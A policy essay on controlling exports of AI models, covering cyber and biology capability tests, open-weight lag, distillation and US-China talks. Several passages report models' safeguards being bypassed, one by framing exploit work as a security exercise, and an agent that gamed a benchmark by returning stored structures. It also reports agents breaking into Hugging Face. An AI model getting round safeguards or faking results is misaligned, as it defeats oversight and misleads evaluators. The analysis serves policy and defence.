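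SIPRI suggests looking at how a developer selected and labelled the training data, which can show what the model is for. This should work when a weapons maker commissions its own data set, but much less well when a model is trained on a large part of the internet.

These rules generally exempt basic scientific research and anything in the public domain, so a developer can remove a model from control by publishing it, as under China's draft. Catch-all controls can cover a general-purpose model, but they usually apply only to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, or to military use in countries under a UN arms embargo. They would not usually cover a criminal gang that wants a model to hack hospitals.

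Governments could avoid both tests by listing the models themselves, as SIPRI suggests for specific technologies such as facial recognition. They would then have to define which models they meant, though for cyberattacks they at least have a test to start from.

### How the British and American testers examined Kimi K3

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Governments can evidently measure a model's capabilities before its weights are published, which can't be undone, though the testers could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

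One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

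The other test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The model started with a foothold in the network and had to complete a chain of 32 steps. It had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best finished six and seven times.

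The simulation is easier than a real break-in because nobody defends the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker, and the designers made sure that an attack route exists. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access and told it to attack. That claim is fairly modest but clear, and it could be the basis of a list entry.

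### A sample entry

An entry modelled on those for machine tools and centrifuge tubes might read: "Any AI model that completes the 32-step simulated intrusion in at least half of its attempts." This sets a numerical threshold for a measurable property. The property is also necessary for use as a weapon, since a model that cannot get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through a defended one.

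Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed over hundreds, so the table shows 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method. Each interval is roughly the range of true success rates consistent with the result.

| Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval | Result under the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kimi K3) | 2–40% | Not listed |
| 6 | 31–83% | Listed |
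| 7 | 40–89% | Listed |

The first two intervals overlap between 31 and 40 per cent, but this does not show that the models are equally good. If they were, a gap at least this wide would occur only about 6 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. It matters more to an official whether an interval includes the limit of 50 per cent. Kimi K3's interval lies entirely below the limit, so leaving the model off the list is reasonably safe. The intervals for six and seven successes include the limit, so the developer of either model could argue that its true success rate is below 50 per cent and that it scored higher by chance.

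Such errors would be common near the limit. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would succeed in five or more of ten attempts, and so be listed, in about 37 per cent of tests. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would be left off the list in about 17 per cent of tests.

Running more attempts solves most of this problem. Sixty successes in 100 attempts give an interval of about 50 to 69 per cent, with the lower end just above the limit. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full attempt at roughly $85 for two Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026. A hundred attempts would have cost about $8,500, a small sum for a company that trains such models. Agreeing on what counts as a fair attempt is harder.

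### Why the same model gets different scores

A model usually does better if it can work for longer. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how UK AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. About 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. UK AISI warns that a model with 5 per cent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. A developer that wanted to stay off the list could therefore test its model with a small budget, without falsifying the results.

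The entry therefore needs a fixed token budget, but any figure is partly arbitrary because a well-funded attacker can exceed it. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April 2026, the model's performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, according to The Decoder.

A model's capabilities also depend on the software around it. UK AISI gave its models a tool that condenses the history of a long task so they can keep track of it. A control list entry could prescribe a standard set of tools, but a buyer could build better ones after the export. Nuclear suppliers have the same problem with machine tools that buyers improve after delivery, though new software for an AI agent may take only an afternoon to write.

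A developer can also change a model without changing its name. The version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in April finished the network three times in ten, too few to put it on the list. UK AISI later reported that a newer version finished six times in ten, which would have been enough. An AI model would therefore need a new test after every substantial update, whereas a centrifuge tube stays the same width after its licence is granted.

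Model safeguards can also affect test scores. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer layers of protection on the American models to measure the most they could do, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attacking. With the protections on, the strongest models might have scored lowest. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) has no score for Claude Fable 5 because the model refused when tested on building biological software.

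Whether to test a model with its safeguards off depends on what the buyer gets. Someone who receives the weights can remove the safeguards, so a test for exporting weights should switch them off. A customer with hosted access gets the model with its filters on, and there is a good case for testing it that way, with experts trying to get past the filters. The same model could then need a licence for exporting its weights but not for hosted access.

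The developer is a poor choice of tester because it has an interest in a low score. A government laboratory could test every developer's models with the same budget and tools, much as NIST is meant to test DNA screening services under the new American policy.

The entry would also need frequent revision. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the network, in April, and by July four closed models and the open-weight Kimi K3 had done so. In July, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The Australia Group's faster changes have taken about as long to reach American law. Members would soon have to choose between keeping an entry for something anyone can download and raising the limit past an attack they still consider dangerous.

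### The trial with 153 novices

Biological capabilities are harder to test, because a test has to measure whether a person can do something in a laboratory with the model that they could not do without it. A model's good answers to questions are only weak evidence of that. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the evaluation group METR (2026), but nobody knew how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory.

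*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on how AI models affect novices' laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, without a teacher.

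Participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so the models made no measurable difference to this outcome.

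AI may still have helped somewhat. In the group with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the group without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

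The result is less reassuring than the headline figures, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take around 300 people in each group.

### What has changed since mid-2025

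Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since both models and users improve. A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks suggests that the models' mistakes were a large part of the problem. In the DNA task, participants had to pick the right pieces from a collection and choose a way to join them, desk work that a model ought to do well. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right.

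*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined which pieces participants used. Only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Those 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, the hands-on work looks like less of an obstacle than the trial first suggested. The analysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a reason to expect more help from today's models, but the analysis can't show how much more because it examined only advice and did not test new beginners in a laboratory.

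AI already helps novices substantially with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

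Specialists disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience limits misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Automation may reduce even that need. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents now turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. However, people built that laboratory, prepare its supplies and fix some of its breakdowns, and *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that the Shanghai work does not show that novices can do anything dangerous with the system.

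The trial took eight weeks, its results appeared six months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while it was still running. No regime could wait for such a trial before every export, so a biological entry on a control list would have to rely on faster tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's newest ones, which include a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. Existing question sets quickly become less useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) finds that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones that may matter most for real risks.

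If the 2025 trial's results hold more generally, computer-based tests overstate what a beginner can do in practice. A biological control-list entry based on these tests would therefore tend to cover models too early. Early listing may be acceptable if it leads to a licence requirement and some questions about the buyer, but much less so if it leads to a ban.

### Specialised biological models

Specialised models are also part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 AI models in biology, many of them for designing proteins or small molecules. Few of these would come near a limit based on compute, size or general rank.

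Governments could list the riskiest biological tools by name, as they do with pathogens, but such tools are becoming easy to rebuild. Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave coding agents a published description of a tool, the original training data, one graphics chip and 12 hours without internet access, then compared each copy with the original on a single measure. Such a chip can perform at most roughly 10¹⁹ operations in 12 hours, one ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ in the Chinese draft.

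One target was a molecular design tool whose developers had never released its code. All four agents roughly matched its performance, even with only the paper's abstract. Another target was ProteinMPNN, a well-known tool that proposes a protein sequence for a given shape. With the full paper, Claude Opus 5 beat the original, and Kimi K3's best copy reached 98 per cent of the original's score. An attempt cost about $13 for the molecular design tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

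The agents did much worse on RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates new protein structures. Opus 5's best attempt scored 60 per cent, and its structures had an unnaturally narrow range of shapes. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original, but it had returned known structures from a lookup table instead of building a working model.

These results probably overstate the agents' ability somewhat. A copy that does well on one measure may be worse in other ways, and the agents may have memorized public code for two of the tools. They also received the right data, which someone copying a restricted tool might not have. Controlling sensitive training data is therefore more promising than controlling a tool's name or code.

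A general-purpose agent can also use specialised tools, though SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes this use as inconsistent. Testing the agent and the tool separately could miss what they can do together.

### Publishing the test

An exporter needs to know what a test involves to classify its own model, but publishing a test of dangerous knowledge could reveal that knowledge. Questions that distinguish models able to help with a pathogen from those that are not would show readers which steps matter, and the marking scheme would give them the answers. A detailed set of simulated attacks could likewise be used to train attackers, human or AI. Publishing the limit for a centrifuge tube is fairly harmless by comparison, because knowing that the list stops at 650 mm does not teach a buyer how to make a rotor.

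Publishing the tasks also makes the test less reliable. A developer can train on them, deliberately or by using internet data that contains them, and the model's score then reflects memory as well as ability. OpenAI had to build a second set of exploit tasks for GPT-6 Astra for this reason.

The research group SecureBio reports only overall scores so that developers cannot tailor their models to particular questions. It also forbids developers from training on its tests, and may refuse to run an evaluation if the protections against misuse are too weak. The White House went further and classified its threshold.

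A regime could publish the pass mark, the budget, the permitted tools and a general description of the tasks, while a few government laboratories keep the tasks themselves secret and replace them regularly. Developers would then know roughly what to expect. But every member would have to either trust those laboratories' results or receive the tasks and run them itself. As close allies, Britain and the United States could test Kimi K3 together. Governments that suspect each other of hacking would be much less willing to exchange a collection of working attacks.

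## Free-riders and membership in a regime for AI models

A control list restrains only the suppliers that adopt it. If the leading developers withhold a dangerous capability and an outsider publishes a model that has it six months later, the leaders have delayed its spread by six months. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough guide to how long the leaders can delay the spread of a capability on their own.

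### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in October 2026, using an index of cyber capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu had released in August. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

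The gap in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, it counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights were published. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months.

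The lag grows each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so estimates depend on when it is measured, as well as on the tests used. Epoch AI put the general lag at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In July, UK AISI estimated the lag for cyber at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, so the public results may understate the lag.

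These figures count from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their real lead longer.

### What the leaders gain by holding back

Suppose the leaders hold a capability back for *D* months and the best open-weight developer outside their group is *L* months behind. Attackers get the capability after *D* months or *L* months, whichever is shorter. If *L* is 6.5, holding back for three months delays attackers by three months, but holding back for two years delays them by only 6.5 months.

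This assumes that the followers advance at the same speed whatever the leaders do. If the followers learn from the leaders' public models, withholding those models slows the followers down and gives the leaders more time. If someone steals the weights, the leaders may gain no time.

An additional supplier that withholds a dangerous capability delays its availability only if that supplier would otherwise have been the next to release it. Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If another company had already published an equally capable model, the delay would have achieved very little.

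Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best real example so far of a supplier restricting a dangerous capability. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 appeared about four months later, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it too can build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Zhipu, but US government testers had also just published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities.

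### What defenders can do with the time

The organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software within a few months. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

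A fix can also help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone who reads it can work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in Firefox. They gave the model up to 48 hours per attempt and only information that was public when each version came out.

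The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file from the user's computer. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

The experiment was harder than you would guess from the price. The researchers spent more than $100,000 setting it up, and similar attacks on Chrome failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. But an attacker who copied the finished method would not have to pay for the setup.

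Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can ship them, move fixes from test versions to users faster, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but that may not be fast enough when a model needs less than two days to develop an attack. Giving defenders a head start is therefore most useful for software whose makers can deliver updates quickly, and may do little for a hospital that runs ten-year-old equipment.

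Some commentators think the leaders' restraint no longer matters much. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are now too close to the leaders for anyone to limit these abilities to well-meaning users. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which some called "Black October", and an emergency effort to repair the affected software. He thinks the strain on security teams looks like the system working. If so, more time would have helped the teams, though it would not have prevented the wave.

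A delay of a few months probably helps less against biological weapons, because human immunity can't be updated the way software can and existing defences take longer to build. The new American DNA screening policy, for example, will not take full effect until October 2027. The lag in biology may also be short. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks it received.

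### Why nobody can recall released weights

A nuclear supplier keeps some influence after a sale because reactors need fresh fuel and spare parts. A supplier that comes to regret the sale can stop delivering them. Russia, for example, suspended its fuel shipments to India's Tarapur plant in 2004.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they need no further deliveries to keep using it. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but people who already have the file can still use it and pass on perfect copies. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that they can also remove the model's safeguards quickly and easily.

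The developer can still withhold the next model. This gives it some influence over a company that wants to stay up to date, but very little over an attacker whose current copy is good enough. The attacker needs computers to run the model, which is one reason to control chips.

For the same reason, nobody can take an open-weight model away from a defender. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which then tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The models' filters blocked the work because the requests included real attack commands from the logs and so looked like an attacker's. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A regime that stopped open releases would need another way to give such defenders a capable model in an emergency.

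### Distillation

A leader that sells hosted access may also be supplying its competitors, who can use distillation to train their own models on its model's answers. The leader's filters and monitoring do not carry over to a follower's model, but they limit what the follower can copy directly. If the leader's model refuses to write exploits, the follower gets no exploits to train on. However, hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which the follower's model can learn from ordinary answers.

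In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models. On 8 September three American agencies, including the NSA, formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

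China called the accusation "groundless". Its commerce ministry had responded at greater length in the summer, after the first accusations against Moonshot. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, the ministry argued that the Americans had no evidence and that American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves. It also pointed to the very short interval between the release of American models and their Chinese competitors.

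The dates partly support that last argument. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to help create Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 about five weeks before Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3, but Fable 5 was switched off for more than half of that time, so Moonshot could have used it for only about 18 days. That is long enough to collect many answers for the last stage of training, but probably too short for Fable 5 to account for most of Kimi K3's ability. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for much longer.

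Specialists disagree about how much distillation explains the performance of Chinese models. According to an April 2026 White House memorandum, distilled models do not match the originals' full performance and only appear comparable on selected tests (quoted in Lebovic 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). Lebovic replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.1. Dean Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. His view carries some weight because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Uren reports that Lambert also considers the effect overstated and expects distillation to matter less as training methods change.

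Zhipu produced a model with the same kind of ability about four months after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the public. This suggests that a follower does not need access to the model it catches up with. The evidence is limited, though, because Zhipu could have learned from other strong models that went on public sale in the meantime.

If distillation explains much of the followers' progress, the leaders can lengthen their lead by checking customers more carefully and warning one another about suspicious accounts. They would have to do this together, or a distiller could move to another company. If distillation explains little, these measures would still protect the leaders' business but would do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

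### A regime of leading developers

The smallest regime would include only the companies with the best closed models. They could act quickly, and they already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. But competition law would limit what they could agree to, and the free-riders would all be outside the regime.

Deciding which companies belong would also be hard. Amazon is a member of the forum, but on 1 December 2026 it published the weights of Ergo, now the best American open-weight model. By Raschka's method, Ergo was 177 days behind the leaders on 3 December. The table shows estimates, based on these figures, of how long different groups could delay the spread of a general capability by withholding it.

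| Who holds back | Best open-weight model outside the group | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the best closed models | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| All American and allied developers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| All American, allied and Chinese developers | The best that a developer elsewhere can build | Unknown, probably longer |

Persuading Amazon to stop would not lengthen the delay if Moonshot continued. If the Chinese developers stopped and Amazon continued, the delay would be six months at most. These figures are for general ability, and the developers may rank differently on cyber capabilities, especially because Moonshot removed some hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

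Outsiders would also suspect the leading companies' motives, because free models take customers away from companies that sell access. Uren cites a source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that every few months the leading companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models. The companies might be right about the danger, but an agreement among them would look much like a cartel.

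### The United States and its allies

Governments could solve the competition-law problem by requiring restraint instead of leaving companies to agree on it. The closest that allied governments have come to doing this is a statement from the security ministers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, who met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) says that they discussed which characteristics of an AI model might require additional government scrutiny and compared lessons from officials' rehearsals for AI emergencies.

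A control list begins with that kind of discussion. But the ministers published no characteristics and did not promise to license anything or to respect one another's refusals. Their firmest commitment on models was to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security. Four of the five governments depend heavily on the United States for those models, and the American export order had cut off their access two months earlier.

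Access also divided the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies including France, Germany, Italy and Japan. On 29 May its digital ministers adopted a shared document on the opportunities of openness in AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness opportunities* (2026). Li's *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (2026) reports that by the leaders' meeting in June, the argument had moved to who may use the most powerful systems, on what conditions, and whether a government may switch them off.

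Most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group joined as suppliers, with exports they could withhold. In an AI regime of American allies, most members would have no leading model of their own. They could still contribute. Britain has one of the best testing institutes, the Netherlands makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and all of them have data centres and customers. But they would join mainly to secure their own supply of models, and the Chinese developers would remain outside.

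### Talks between the United States and China

Including China would bring in the main publishers of strong open-weight models. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the United States was preparing in early September 2026 to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also suggested that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. It wanted to raise distillation too, and worried that a Chinese company might soon have a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

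Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had established an AI dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 26 September, however, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and scheduled another AI dialogue for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The outcome of the November dialogue, if it took place, is unclear.

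Unlike a denial notification, the incident channel would be for officials to use after something had gone wrong. They could use it, for example, to explain that runaway software, not the Chinese army, had launched an attack from Chinese computers. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not stop anyone from obtaining a model.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries could set up such a channel without first trusting each other, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities. The governments would still have to name contacts, agree on how to classify incidents, and answer when the other side calls. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel is easily achievable but expects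 little change in the competition, and says the plan leaves out companies.

Self-policing by laboratories would bring companies into the regime. Gene synthesis offers some precedent, since two large Chinese manufacturers have joined a consortium founded by American and European firms. But those manufacturers had little to lose by adopting a common screening protocol. If an American AI developer told Moonshot how attackers had got past the American developer's filters, it might be helping a company that the US government accuses of theft. Exchanging narrower information, such as warnings about criminal groups that use both countries' models, seems more realistic.

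The American and Soviet governments cooperated on nuclear exports because both feared new nuclear powers. China has reason to fear strong hacking models too, because criminals can use them against Chinese banks as easily as American ones. Uren doubts that Beijing will long tolerate the publication of increasingly powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. In the two-supplier example, restraint would be easier to sustain if the expected harm to China were greater.

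Each government also fears that the other will use safety to get ahead. Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world, and Beijing objects to measures that would stop it from catching up. A promise to hold back models above a certain level burdens the leading country less than the one trying to catch up, if the leader has already passed that level and can keep using its models privately.

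### What could reward joining or punish leaving

Access to restricted models would appeal most to countries that cannot build their own. Britain or Canada might accept common rules in return for early access to the next model like Mythos. China would gain much less, because its own models are only a few months behind the restricted ones.

Chips are a stronger incentive for China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. More chips in exchange for restraint would be highly valuable to Chinese developers. But the chips would also help them train better models, and the United States restricts chip sales partly to prevent that.

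Governments could also close their markets to companies that break the rules. Bessent said in July that the United States might impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies or put them on the Entity List, which would require American firms to get a licence before supplying them. Such measures could hurt a company that needs American technology or sells hosted access abroad. But it would be hard to stop people from using weights they can download for free, and many American companies would object. The Chinese commerce ministry cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions.

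Countries have less reason to join a regime if they can get the reward for joining without accepting the conditions, as India did when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it. The same could happen if one government sold chips to a country that the others were trying to bring into the regime.

### Controlling chips instead of models

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments should build a regime around chips. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. Chips are physical objects, and the data centres that house them are large, expensive and hard to hide. A few governments could control the supply without defining which models are dangerous.

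He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would certify each country's regulation of the most advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Governments would first register every such chip under a unique number, then track who held the chips and check a random sample, and later build in security features. Access to chips would be the reward for joining, and regulators within each country could also make companies' access conditional on compliance.

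The proposal assumes that better models will keep requiring much more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much less attractive if that stopped being true, if developers found much more efficient methods, or if they could spread training across many small sites. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, yet the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. This suggests that even a large shortage of chips delays a determined competitor by months rather than years. It does not show that chip controls have failed, because the lag might be even shorter if China had more chips.

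Chip controls also do little to restrict models that are already public, because a couple of rented servers can run Kimi K3 and some specialised biological tools need even less hardware. The controls are better suited to limiting the number of future suppliers. A country that cannot train a leading model cannot become the next free-rider, and the remaining suppliers have fewer parties to negotiate with.

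### Countries that depend on other people's models

Under a regime of a few suppliers, foreigners would decide which AI most countries may use. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, because a country is at a serious disadvantage if its attackers have them and its defenders do not. The cost of training a leading model has been rising by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so few dependent states can afford to build their own.

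After the American export order of June 2026, President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Developing countries have made similar complaints about other supplier regimes, including in the "peaceful uses" dispute at the United Nations.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. They also suggest that these states run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models in reserve, pool resources with their neighbours, train specialists and attend to basic security. The June order had no published criteria, no notice period and, at first, no exception for allies. A useful guarantee would have to include all three. For example, it might promise hospitals and national cyber defence teams 90 days' notice, except in a narrowly defined emergency.

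Dependent states would have reason to doubt even a detailed promise. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States let the world use GPS but kept the ability to deny service in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are harder to believe, because the models belong to private companies that also answer to shareholders and creditors.

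Open-weight models are currently the cheapest protection against being cut off by suppliers, but they are also the models a regime's members would most want to restrict. A country that keeps a Chinese model in reserve would lose future versions if China joined the regime and stopped publishing its best models. That country would have good reason to oppose the regime, or to help free-riders, unless it received reliable access to hosted models in return. But the more reliable suppliers make that access, the less freedom they have to cut off a country whose users misuse it.
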